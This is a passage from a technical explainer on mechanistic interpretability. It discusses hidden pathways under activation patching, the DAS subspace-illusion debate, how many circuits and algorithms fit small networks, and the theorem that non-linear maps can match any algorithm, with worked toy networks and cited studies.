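| B, case 2, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both B states into A, so an experimenter who looks only at the class would count two successes. In case 2, the new answer comes from k1, which also produces the answer for one of the natural A states. In case 1, it comes entirely from k3, which is zero on all four natural states, so this success is no evidence about how the network recognises A. Grant and colleagues call k3 a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but influences behaviour after an intervention.

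### A change that appears only in another context

A hidden pathway can also change behaviour in situations that the experiment did not include. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a context value v, which could stand for something elsewhere in the input. The class with the highest of these scores wins, and ties go to the earlier letter:

A: k1 + k2 + 0.5·k3

B: 0.25

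C: k3 + v − 1

| State | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | C wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either B state, no patch | 0 | 0.25 | v − 1 | v > 1.25 |
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | v − 1 | v > 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | v − 1 | v > 1.5 |
| B, case 1, after the patch | 0.25 | 0.25 | v − 0.5 | v > 0.75 |

With v = 0, the patch in case 1 works as intended and gives A. Once v exceeds 0.75, the patched network answers C. Grant and colleagues note that natural states do not lead to C while v is below 1, and the weights imply that this holds up to 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network therefore answers C when no natural state would do so in the same context.

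Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Finding every such change would require testing an intervention in all possible contexts, which they consider infeasible.

### When divergence is harmless

Some divergent states make no difference to later computation. A weight matrix W ignores any change δ for which Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) = Wh. These changes form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ, such as all the remaining layers. The behavioural null-space relative to a set X of states is

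N(ψ, X) = {δ : ψ(x + δ) = ψ(x) for all x in X}

In the two-unit network, y = ReLU(h1 − 5·h2), so adding (5, 1) to a hidden state never changes the output. If x1 never exceeds 3, moving the state from (3, 0.3) to (8, 1.3) takes it far outside the natural range but leaves the output at 1.5.

This move is harmless to the claim that the output depends on h1 − 5·h2. It would mislead someone measuring how much the brake normally subtracts, because it raises that amount from 1.5 to 6.5. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support, and that no list of harmless divergences would hold for every claim. Researchers may also push a network outside its natural states on purpose, for example to check that a direction has no effect.

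The set X matters too, because adding (1, 0) changes nothing at (3, 2), where the brake holds the output at 0, but raises the output from 3 to 4 at (3, 0).

### Detecting a wrong mechanism

One check is to move a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural states from the intended class and see whether the effect remains. In case 1 of the small circuit, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused the switch to A. But the patched state in case 2 has the same nearest mixture, so the check also removes the effect there, even though that effect came from k1. The mixture is also a state that no input produces.

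*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) instead limits later units to the range they have in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In the small circuit, this sets k3 to zero and leaves k1 alone, so the effect disappears in case 1 and remains in case 2. The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random right-mechanism one. Guessing gives 0.5. When single units left their natural range, the AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for every model. When every unit stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, it fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with nearby natural ones raised it to 0.73 to 0.85 in some cases but left it near 0.5 in others.

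In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. This suggests that cases like k3 are rare in those models. It is weaker evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values, which interchange interventions are especially likely to create.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automatically classifies divergence as harmless or harmful. It flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance, which is measured relative to natural variation, exceeds 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10 per cent of the original difference in scores. A distance above 2 is unusual for a single number, but almost every natural state exceeds it when a component consists of hundreds of numbers that vary independently. The effect threshold can also miss harmful patches, because a patch with a small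 effect in the tested context could still cause a dormant change that appears in another.

### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Grant and colleagues add a second objective to DAS training, the counterfactual latent loss. For each patched state ĥ, they take natural states that already have the values the patch should produce and average them to get h_CL. The loss is

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

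This loss is small when the patched state is near that average and points in a similar direction. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving it a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They then tested a modified loss on artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS training gave an accuracy of 99.7 per cent and a divergence of 0.032, while training with the modified loss alone gave 99.9 per cent and 0.007. The two directions were almost equally accurate, but the one trained with the modified loss kept the patched states much closer to natural ones.

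The difference mattered more when Grant and colleagues trained a direction on one group of classes and tested it on another. Directions trained with the new loss transferred better. In a regression over 30 training runs, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as divergence in training rose (R² = 0.73). However, the runs used three combinations of objectives, so part of the correlation may reflect the objectives rather than divergence.

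The method also requires researchers to know which natural states have the intended values. This is easy with artificial data but hard for a concept such as harm. The method reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to distinguish the two.

Steering often moves an activation in a straight line, which may pass through states the network never reaches by itself. If the states it does reach form a circle, for example, a line between opposite points crosses the empty centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along a curved surface fitted to those the network produces by itself.

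### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier described a hidden pathway that DAS itself can find. Their example is a network that copies its input:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2·h2 + h3

The output does not depend on h1, so h1 is disconnected. The unit h2 is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero but is always 0. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

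With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect, although that direction does not involve h3. The two inputs give different values of h1, and the swap adds half of that difference to h2, which produces the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. A search that scores directions only by the output cannot distinguish this direction from h3, even though no input makes h2 equal 2.

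The new state is longer than the base state and shorter than the source state, so a check that measured only the lengths of activations, like one of those used for Gemma 3, would detect nothing unusual.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2, using the kind of sentence about Mary and John that revealed its backup heads. They used DAS to search for a direction that records which name came first, then measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

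| Part swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so "reads" here refers only to the three attention heads that copy the name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the experimenters removed the part that these heads don't read. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when they removed its unread part, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer.

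The MLP result has two possible explanations. The MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and the swap changed only one of them. Or the MLP might play no part in the task until the swap activates a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues think the second is more likely, because they found similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and they doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. They recommend using DAS in places that all the relevant information must pass through, especially the residual stream, and checking a direction in other ways besides measuring its effect on the output.

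### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary partly in directions that have no effect on later layers, so a direction that describes this variation may have a large component with no effect and still not be spurious. They see such results as discoveries about how networks spread information across units.

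They also argue that h3 fails the test for the illusion even though it carries the signal in the copying network. They split the direction of h3 into the part that the output reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the part it ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they swapped along the first part alone, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of the full effect.

This number depends on the scale chosen. Wu and colleagues left the first part at its reduced length, while the usual swap formula requires a direction of length 1. At length 1, the swap restores the full effect and h3 passes, but the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes because this network's output depends on only one direction. With the shorter vectors, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, which is more than h3 keeps. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network at either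 length, although it may be more informative in GPT-2, where later computation depends on hundreds of directions from the MLP.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time, so they think the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component rarely decides the answer alone. On average, GPT-2 prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent reduction on the scale they used lowers this to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though the answer stays the same.

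In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that change a remembered fact, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that training a direction on a single pair of facts almost guarantees a meaningless fit. This objection does not apply to the name task, whose test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

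### Why a part can outperform the whole

In GPT-2, swapping the MLP direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole MLP activation had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. When an activation is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each one add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together have an opposite effect.

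In the copying network, swapping the whole state from x = 1 to x = 5 changes the output by 4, which is exactly the sum of the separate contributions. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 4, its perpendicular partner (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and h3 contributes 4. Someone who measured only the first direction would not see that the second cancels it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess in language models to training objectives that keep rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a direction that DAS learned for the sentiment of film reviews changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

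It is therefore useful to compare the effect of swapping a learned direction with that of swapping the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. In GPT-2, even the residual-stream direction has a somewhat larger effect than the whole stream, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent. The direction may record name order, as Makelov and colleagues believe, but part of its measured effect may come from the training objective.

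### Which interventions an explanation must cover

The theory of causal abstraction gives more than one answer to whether an explanation should hold in states the network never reaches by itself. Geiger and colleagues, in their work on computational explanation, distinguish two relations between a network and a simpler model. In an exact transformation, the network and the simpler model must respond in matching ways to every intervention that the translation between them covers, which may include setting values that no input produces. Constructive abstraction is a special case in which each variable of the simpler model corresponds to its own group of units. It concerns only interventions constrained by what happens in the network on actual inputs.

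One of their example networks shows the difference. It compares two numbers by computing

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

If x1 and x2 are equal, both units are 0. Otherwise, exactly one of them is positive. The proposed explanation is that the pair stores "equal" when h1 = h2 and "different" otherwise, which is correct for every input. Suppose an experimenter sets both units to 5. Under the proposed rule, this means "equal", but the next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so it responds as if the numbers differed by 10. No input makes both units positive, so this failure doesn't make the explanation wrong about what the network does on its inputs, but it would be a reason not to use the rule to steer the network.

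Even if each group of units only takes values from actual inputs, the whole state may be one that no input produces. In the copying network, when x = 1, replacing only h1 with its value from x = 5 gives (5, 0, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally even though each of its values does. The change is harmless there only because the output ignores h1.

The restriction also depends on which inputs count as actual. A jailbreak that strings together unusual tokens may produce activations that ordinary prompts never do. If such an input produced the state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) in Grant and colleagues' circuit, k3 would become part of the network's real behaviour. Developers can therefore use a patching result to learn what an attacker might trigger, even if it tells them little about ordinary prompts.

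## Why the same evidence can fit several internal accounts

Even if every intervention keeps a network within its natural states, the results may support more than one account of how the network works. This ambiguity can persist after researchers have run every possible input, so it is a different problem from not knowing what the network does on untested inputs.

### What tests leave open

Suppose a program returns 0, 1 and 2 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Perhaps it returns whatever number it receives. But the same results fit every function of the form

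f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added term is zero at all three tested inputs. At x = 3 the function gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c. A fourth test at x = 3 would settle c but would leave room for a further term that is zero at all four inputs. No finite number of tests removes the problem. In the same way, nobody who keeps x2 at or below 1 can distinguish the two-unit network from one that has no brake.

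Researchers who have a network's weights can calculate its output for any given input. They still can't go through every possible input to a language model, so they rely on short explanations such as "this direction causes refusal". Testing more inputs can show that an explanation predicts the wrong output, but it may not show which explanation is right when several predict the output correctly.

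### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability tests pick out a single explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit.

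Researchers tried two common ways of looking for an explanation. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after everything else has been deleted, and then interpret its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for units that match its variables under interchange interventions.

| What Méloux and colleagues counted in the XOR network | Number |
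|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Ways to match either of two algorithms to units with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent | 159 |

The two algorithms were "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Each matched the network perfectly in at least one place. A separate search produced 56 limited-depth formulas for XOR, so the figure of 159 covers only a small part of the possibilities.

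One reason so many interpretations fit is that a unit can have more than two values, while a logic gate has only "true" and "false". Consider a unit that computes A + B. Its value is 0 if both inputs are false, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are. The unit can be read as OR if only 0 counts as "false", or as AND if both 0 and 1 do. An interpretation also has to fit the later units, which rules out some of these choices, but the number of combinations still grows as the remaining choices for each unit are multiplied together.

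As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates.

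They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three units each before the output, contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' behaviour. Each circuit can be combined with the earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 too.

Some of this disagreement is mild. Méloux and colleagues count "the value is in layer 1" and "the value is in layer 2" as incompatible explanations even when the first layer passes the value to the second unchanged. Two different algorithms also both passed with perfect scores, which is more serious. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be smaller in large language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models needs to show why.

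### Two rival circuits in four units

A network with four hidden units shows how two circuits can both pass. It computes XOR from inputs A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

p = ReLU(A − B)

q = ReLU(B − A)

r = ReLU(A + B)

s = ReLU(A + B − 1)

score = p + q + r − 2s

The answer is "true" if the score is above 0.5. The units p and q compare the inputs, while r and s count how many are true.

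| A | B | Score from p and q alone | Score from r and s alone | Score of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On the four ordinary inputs, either pair of units gives the right answer without the other. A researcher who found p and q first could report that the network compares its inputs, and a colleague who found r and s first could report that it counts them. Both circuits would have zero error.

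Interventions outside the proposed circuit show that both accounts are incomplete. If A and B are both 0, raising r to 1 changes the answer to "true", although p and q stay at 0. Raising p to 1 has the same effect while r and s stay at 0. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard of this kind, under which an explanation must give causal grounds for leaving components out. Here it leads to the better explanation that the network computes XOR twice and adds the results.

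### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Algorithms can also fit too easily because of the map that researchers use to find them in the network. Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates and swaps some of them between inputs. The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. In principle, any reversible map φ could supply the new coordinates:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b) with some coordinates taken from φ(h_s))

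As before, h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any reversible map, it can match any algorithm to any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts and of digital images.
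- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly have this property if one ignores rounding. The two-unit network lacks it, because h2 is 0 for every x2 up to 1.
- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output. A few language models may have tokens that they can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.
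- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **The right answers.** Without intervention, the network gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

The last assumption limits the result, so a network that adds numbers does not match an algorithm for chess. But every algorithm for addition would match the network equally well, however it works.

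A network that computes AND can show how the proof works. Its hidden units copy the inputs, so h1 = p and h2 = q, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.5. Consider a strange algorithm that gives the same answers. It first computes a variable v, which is 1 if p and q differ, and then answers "true" if at least one input is true and v is 0. Nothing in the network compares p with q. The map can nevertheless be built in three steps:

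1. Give each of the four natural states a label with two numbers: (1, 1) for p = 0, q = 0; (2, 2) for p = 0, q = 1; (3, 3) for p = 1, q = 0; and (4, 4) for p = 1, q = 1.
2. Let the left number stand for v. Each left number belongs to only one input, so a list is enough to find v: it is 0 for 1 and 4, and 1 for 2 and 3.
3. Choose where each mixed label leads. Swapping the left number from p = 1, q = 1 into p = 0, q = 1 gives (4, 2), which no input produces. The algorithm predicts "true" here, because v is now 0 and q is 1. The map can therefore turn (4, 2) into any unused activations that make the network answer "true", such as h1 = 2, h2 = 2.

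Step 3 works for all twelve mixed labels. The other four swaps replace a number with itself, so they change nothing. All 16 swaps therefore agree with the strange algorithm, which gives an IIA of 100 per cent.

The general proof uses the same idea for infinitely many inputs. There are always enough labels and unused activations because the real numbers are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list can't include them all. In effect, the map stores the answers that the algorithm would give. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and stress that the theorem doesn't show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data or whether it would work on new inputs.

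### Perfect scores for untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and trained them to make the swaps agree with a chosen algorithm. On the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, rotations had fitted the equality algorithms to the third layer much worse than to the earlier ones. With the more powerful maps, the algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer suggested where the network stores its variables. For an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in the best of five runs.

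They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest models had learned the task after full training, but the powerful maps gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The maps gave a lower IIA for the fully trained versions of the two smallest models.

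Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a model gives the expected answer after a swap of internal states. A powerful map can use the swap to put the model into a state that produces that answer. An untrained model can't have learned to use the order of the names to choose between them, so any high IIA it gets must come mostly from the map.

The learned maps worked on sentences outside their training data, but the IIA was low when those sentences used different names from the training sentences. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find their order.

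### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Philosophers had an earlier, similar dispute about computers. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple theories of computation make it trivial to say that a physical object performs a computation, because if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object has one. David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper on whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. He argued that an object performs a computation only if separate parts of the object correspond to separate parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them.

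Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because its matches also satisfy causal requirements. They are still inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives complete control over the network. In the AND example, someone who uses the map to set v to 0 or 1 will always get the answer that the strange algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues suggest that one could even read the proof as a recipe for gaining this control.

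But they think some true claims of this sort explain little. If the goal were only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network, they think it would be hard to ask for more. But few tasks have an exact list of inputs, and in practice people observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what happens beyond it. They may also want to predict the effects of further training. An explanation built on a map that doesn't match how the network works helps little with either goal.

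Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps were strikingly hard to find, even with reversible networks of several layers. In the equality task, this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object into a variable, for which IIA stayed at around 50 per cent. The other algorithms were easy to match, so the difficulty of learning a map does little to prevent false matches.

### Restricting the maps

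The most common way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. For the AND network, this excludes the strange algorithm. When the source is p = 0, q = 0 and the base is p = 0, q = 1, the algorithm predicts "true", but a swap along any single direction gives a sum of at most about 1.21, below the 1.5 needed for "true". Swapping the whole state sets both units to 0, so the sum is still too low.

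In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the scores of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own performance during training. The most powerful maps scored almost perfectly throughout, even before the model had learned anything. This makes linear maps look more informative, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

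Restricting the search to linear representations assumes that networks store information linearly. If a model stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it is absent. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have stored symbols in a clearly non-linear form. For large language models the evidence is disputed, partly because people use "linear" differently. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, but Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear one with several dimensions, since the circle lies in a plane that a rotation could isolate. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear representation.

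Linear maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues searched only for groups of individual units, without any rotation, and still found 159 perfect matches in one small network. The theorem no longer applies when the maps are restricted to linear ones, but small circuits can still fit several explanations.

### Preferring simpler maps

Another option is to allow complex maps but give more credit to simple ones. The Pythia results offer some support for this, because only the deepest maps could match the algorithm reliably at the start of training, but maps with one or two layers also reached a perfect score by the end. The complexity of the map needed may therefore indicate how much of the algorithm is in the model rather than in the map.

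It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Suppose a rotation reaches 90 per cent accuracy and a four-layer map reaches 99 per cent. The extra nine percentage points might come from a real non-linear mechanism or from overfitting, and there is no accepted rule for telling which. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can memorise the answers. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting accuracy together with complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the matter.

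Simplicity is also a weak guide when the candidates are almost equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than a completely different one. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate. Preferring simpler explanations also assumes that training tends to produce simple mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that resemble compression, but the self-repair described earlier shows that trained networks can contain redundant parts.

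### Testing explanations on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues give the most weight to generalisation to new inputs, as in their example of the child who compares pairs of pictures. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on a fixed set of names fall short of this standard. They scored perfectly on those names but failed when the names changed, a failure that tests on the familiar names alone would not have revealed.

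This test is more demanding than requiring a high score on inputs of the same kind, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand how networks store information. But they do have to decide which new inputs belong to the task. In the network with four units, A = B = 0.5 favours the explanation that the network counts, because r and s alone give its answer and p and q alone do not. At A = 2 and B = 0, the result is reversed. A researcher who tried only one of these inputs could easily believe it had settled which explanation was right.

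An explanation can also fail on new inputs for two reasons. It may have been an artefact of the map, as in the untrained models. Or it may have been right about the old inputs, while the network uses a different mechanism for the new ones, as the two-unit network does when x2 rises above 1. A lower score alone does not distinguish these cases. And since any test of generalisation uses a finite sample, success does not show that the explanation holds for the inputs that remain untested.

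### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues also consider that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with Lagrange's equations, which use positions and velocities, or with Hamilton's, which use positions and momenta. Both give the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. If several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and allow people to control it, researchers could likewise use whichever is most convenient.

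The comparison works only if the explanations agree wherever someone intends to use them. The two descriptions of planetary motion agree everywhere. "The network compares its inputs" and "the network counts its inputs" agree on the four ordinary inputs but disagree at A = B = 0.5. A developer who is sure the inputs will always be 0 or 1 can use either explanation to predict the answers. To predict the effect of deleting p and q, the developer would need to know that r and s can produce the answers alone.

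## Networks trained on known rules: where dependence changes with the input

Researchers can check an explanation more strictly when they have chosen the rule a network learns. They then know which inputs distinguish one possible mechanism from another, and can test whether a component keeps its role on all of them.

### A partial match in a logic task

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, on a logic task. Each question contains six symbols, t0 to t5, and the correct answer is "true" when

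(t2 ≠ t4 and t0 ≠ t5) or t1 = t3

The rule is (o1 and o2) or o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are the three comparisons. Each comparison is true in about half the questions. After training, the model answered 99.7 per cent of test questions correctly.

The formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) gives the same answer to every question, so the model could be using either one.

Li, Tan and colleagues therefore searched the model's activations for a direction that stores the final answer. They found an almost perfect match at the last token and, at an earlier token, a direction with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78 per cent. If swaps at that earlier token had no effect and the three comparisons were independent, the score would be about 53 per cent. The direction therefore affects the answer, but the score does not show what the direction stores.

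One possibility is that it stores only o3. In the table below, o4 is "o1 and o2", o5 is the final answer, and 1 means true:

| o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values of o3 and o5 differ only in the row where o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false, so a direction that stores o3 is easy to mistake for one that stores the final answer.

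Suppose an experimenter copies this direction's value from one question (the source) into the network's run on another (the base). This brings in o3 from the source but leaves the base's o4 in place, so the network answers "o4 of the base, or o3 of the source". If the direction stored the final answer, the network would give the source's answer, "o4 of the source, or o3 of the source".

| o4 of the base | o4 of the source | Network's answer | Predicted answer | Share of pairs | Agreement |
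|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | o3 of the source | o3 of the source | 9/16 | Always |
| True | True | True | True | 1/16 | Always |
| False | True | o3 of the source | True | 3/16 | If o3 of the source is true |
| True | False | True | o3 of the source | 3/16 | If o3 of the source is true |

Over all pairs, the two answers agree 13/16 of the time, or 81 per cent. This is close to the measured 78 per cent, even though the calculation assumes the direction stores no information about o1 or o2.

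### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li, Tan and colleagues recommend reporting which inputs an explanation works for, instead of a single average. They draw an interchangeability graph, in which each point is an input and a line joins two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. They include only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the explanation rather than a sign that the model can't do the task.

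The explanation passes every swap within a clique, a set of inputs in which every pair is joined. If the direction stores only o3, two inputs with the same o4 are always joined, and two inputs with different o4 are joined only if o3 is true for both. The largest clique is then the set of all inputs where o4 is false, six of the eight rows in the truth table.

Real networks are noisier, and a few failed swaps could split up a large clique. The method therefore accepts any group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 of them can be unjoined. Checking every possible group would take too long, so a program starts a separate search from each of the ten best-connected inputs. It adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that keeps the share of joined pairs highest, and stops when that share would fall below 98 per cent.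 It then keeps the largest group and can repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

In the logic task, o4 was false for every input in the main group and true for all the others, which suggested that the explanation needed o4 as a separate variable. Li, Tan and colleagues searched for o4 and found a near-perfect match at a later token and a partial match elsewhere. They then grouped the inputs using swaps at the partial match, which led them to divide o4 into o1 and o2. They concluded that the model first combines o1 with o2 and then combines the result with o3, as in the original formula.

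Some groups provide stronger evidence than others. When o4 is false, the final answer changes with o3, so swaps should change it. When o4 is true, the answer is always "true", so even a swap that does nothing counts as a success. The second round has the same weakness, because o1, and therefore o4, was false throughout its main group. Separate searches for each comparison provide better evidence. They found o3 at the first partial match and o1 at the second.

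High agreement within a group is also partly guaranteed, because the program selects the inputs for which swaps succeed. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen question belongs to. One classifier used the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, and another used sparse autoencoder features from the model. Both predicted the groups well, and their predictions mostly matched, so the boundary between groups is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. However, the unseen questions were the same kind as the original questions.

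In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) had already used different explanations for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and to evaluate short logical formulas. In the middle layers of the adding network, swapping internal states between inputs only partly supported each proposed order of addition. They took this to mean that the layers hold different intermediate sums for different inputs.

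The method assigns inputs to explanations as long as the swaps reach a chosen accuracy. The remaining inputs go to a trivial explanation that makes no claim about intermediate steps. Strength here means the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation. Raising the required accuracy usually lowers the strength, because fewer inputs qualify. For the logical formulas, one combination of explanations covered 88 per cent of the 64 possible inputs with no failed swaps, while each of its parts covered less than half.

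### Finding an item in a list

The same approach has been useful for pretrained language models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies had found strong evidence that models answer by position, which here would mean working out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieving the item from that pair. But the strongest evidence came from lists of only two or three groups.

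To test longer lists, they took activations from a second prompt that rearranges the pairs: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They inserted the last token's residual stream into the run on the first prompt. The new answer shows which information the model is using:

- **Jam** means that it uses position, since Ann was in the second pair.
- **Ale** means that it uses the name, since Ann loves ale in the first prompt.
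- **Pie** means that it uses a direct pointer to the answer from the second prompt.

With 20 groups in the list, position controlled a Gemma model's answers for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of its behaviour for groups in the middle. The name and the pointer mattered more there, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated position. An explanation that combined all three mechanisms had 95 per cent agreement with the model's next-token probabilities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

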